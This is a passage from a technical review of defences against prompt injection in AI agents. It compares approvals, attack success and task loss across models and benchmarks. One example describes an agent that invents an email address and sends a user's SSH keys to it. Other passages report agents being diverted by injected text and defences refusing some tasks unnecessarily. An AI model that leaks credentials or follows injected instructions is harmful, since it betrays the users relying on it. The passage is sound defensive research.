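Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, with 84 attack cases on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The basic agent needed an average of one to four approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack diverted it. With each of the four models, it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. With o4-mini, completion on Reddit rose from 36.1% to 63.9%, because injections often confused the basic agent but never reached Prudentia's planner.

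WASP is close to a best case for this design. Users only ask the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the planner never has to read what anyone has written. The result confirms that an agent can complete almost as many tasks with untrusted text hidden when the tasks don't depend on that text.

Autonomy is a useful measure for a company that would otherwise ask its staff to approve everything, but less relevant to someone who already lets an agent run unattended and accepts the risk. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A person might still need to check the agent's work to catch ordinary mistakes or comply with a regulation.

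A system-level defence still leaves some approvals to people or models. Xiang and colleagues argue that the defence can make those decisions easier by replacing an attacker's raw text with a limited set of facts and choices.

### Where the lost tasks go

A defended agent can fail to complete a task because the policy correctly blocks an action, because a label covers too much, or because the model uses the defence's mechanisms badly. Each cause has a different remedy.

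Refusing to pay the electricity bill in the ROPE tests was correct under the policy, because the system had no way to confirm that the account number was genuine. An over-broad label blocked the workshop reminder after the hotel search, even though the reminder's text came entirely from the user.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send some SSH keys, which control access to computers, to Alice Miller, whose email address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI hid the addresses from the planner. The planner should have passed on the hidden value, but it invented an address at example.com and sent the keys there.

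The results from Kolluri and colleagues roughly separate these losses. When a person approves every call, the policy can't stop anything, so the difference between Fides and the basic agent measures the effect of hiding untrusted text. The change when approvals are withdrawn is the work that the labels and policies block. The table gives the change in completed tasks in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of hiding text | Approvals withdrawn, context label | Approvals withdrawn, Fides | Approvals withdrawn, Prudentia |
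|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −15.9 | −33.8 | −6.0 | −18.9 |
| o3-mini | +1.8 | −27.0 | −14.2 | −10.7 |
| o4-mini | +5.6 | −27.6 | −22.5 | −13.8 |
| GPT-5 | +6.6 | −28.9 | −21.8 | −7.3 |

Better models lose less performance from handling the defences' machinery badly. Hiding text lowered GPT-4o's score by 16 points, but the three reasoning models lost nothing and may have gained a little. Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern. With the policies off, GPT-4o averaged 84% with the basic planner and 61% with Fides. In their summary they report a loss of only 6.3%, presumably for the stronger o1.

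Using a better model helps much less when the label is too broad. Withdrawing approvals from the context-label agent lowered its task completion by 27 to 34 points with every model. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o can make a context trusted again after reading a stranger's email. Finer labels do help, since task completion fell less for Fides than for the context-label agent under the same policies.

The loss for Fides grew as the models improved, from 6 points with GPT-4o to 22 with GPT-5. Stronger models probably completed more of the difficult tasks that require reading untrusted text, which are the ones that need approvals. Prudentia's much smaller loss with GPT-5 shows that many of the refusals were avoidable. The policy correctly blocked these calls, but a planner that knew the policy could often complete the task another way.

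A better plan can't help when a value the task needs comes only from an untrusted source. This was the case in 83 of the 96 failed attack-free runs in which ROPE blocked a call. In another 10, the agent had reworded something, such as an event title, so it no longer matched the trusted text. In the last 3, the router had set a stricter rule than the task needed. ROPE blocked nothing in a further 119 failed runs, and the undefended agent failed 100 of those tasks too.

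Some of the 96 runs with blocked calls might have failed without ROPE too. The refusal was correct in 83 of them and unnecessary in 13. A better model might eliminate most of the unnecessary refusals, but completing the other 83 runs would require the user to supply or endorse the value, or a platform to authenticate more of its content, for instance by having an electricity company sign its bills.

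#### Newer models

Most of the AgentDyn figures above come from models released in 2024 or 2025. Li and colleagues chose older models partly because developers had probably trained newer ones on the benchmark's attack text. They also tested eight other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report that the same defences remained inadequate.

The Secure-CUA tests described earlier suggest that a defence's design still affects how many tasks an agent completes, even with 2026 models. The CaMeL-based computer-use agent completed only about a quarter as many web tasks as Secure-CUA did with the same models. A stronger planner evidently doesn't make up for having to plan the whole task without seeing the screen.

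*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, with 41,824 attack runs, and concludes that greater capability does not by itself make an agent robust, so stronger models can still need a defence. Stricter instructions to the model were the most effective single defence in those tests, but their effect on utility varied between models.
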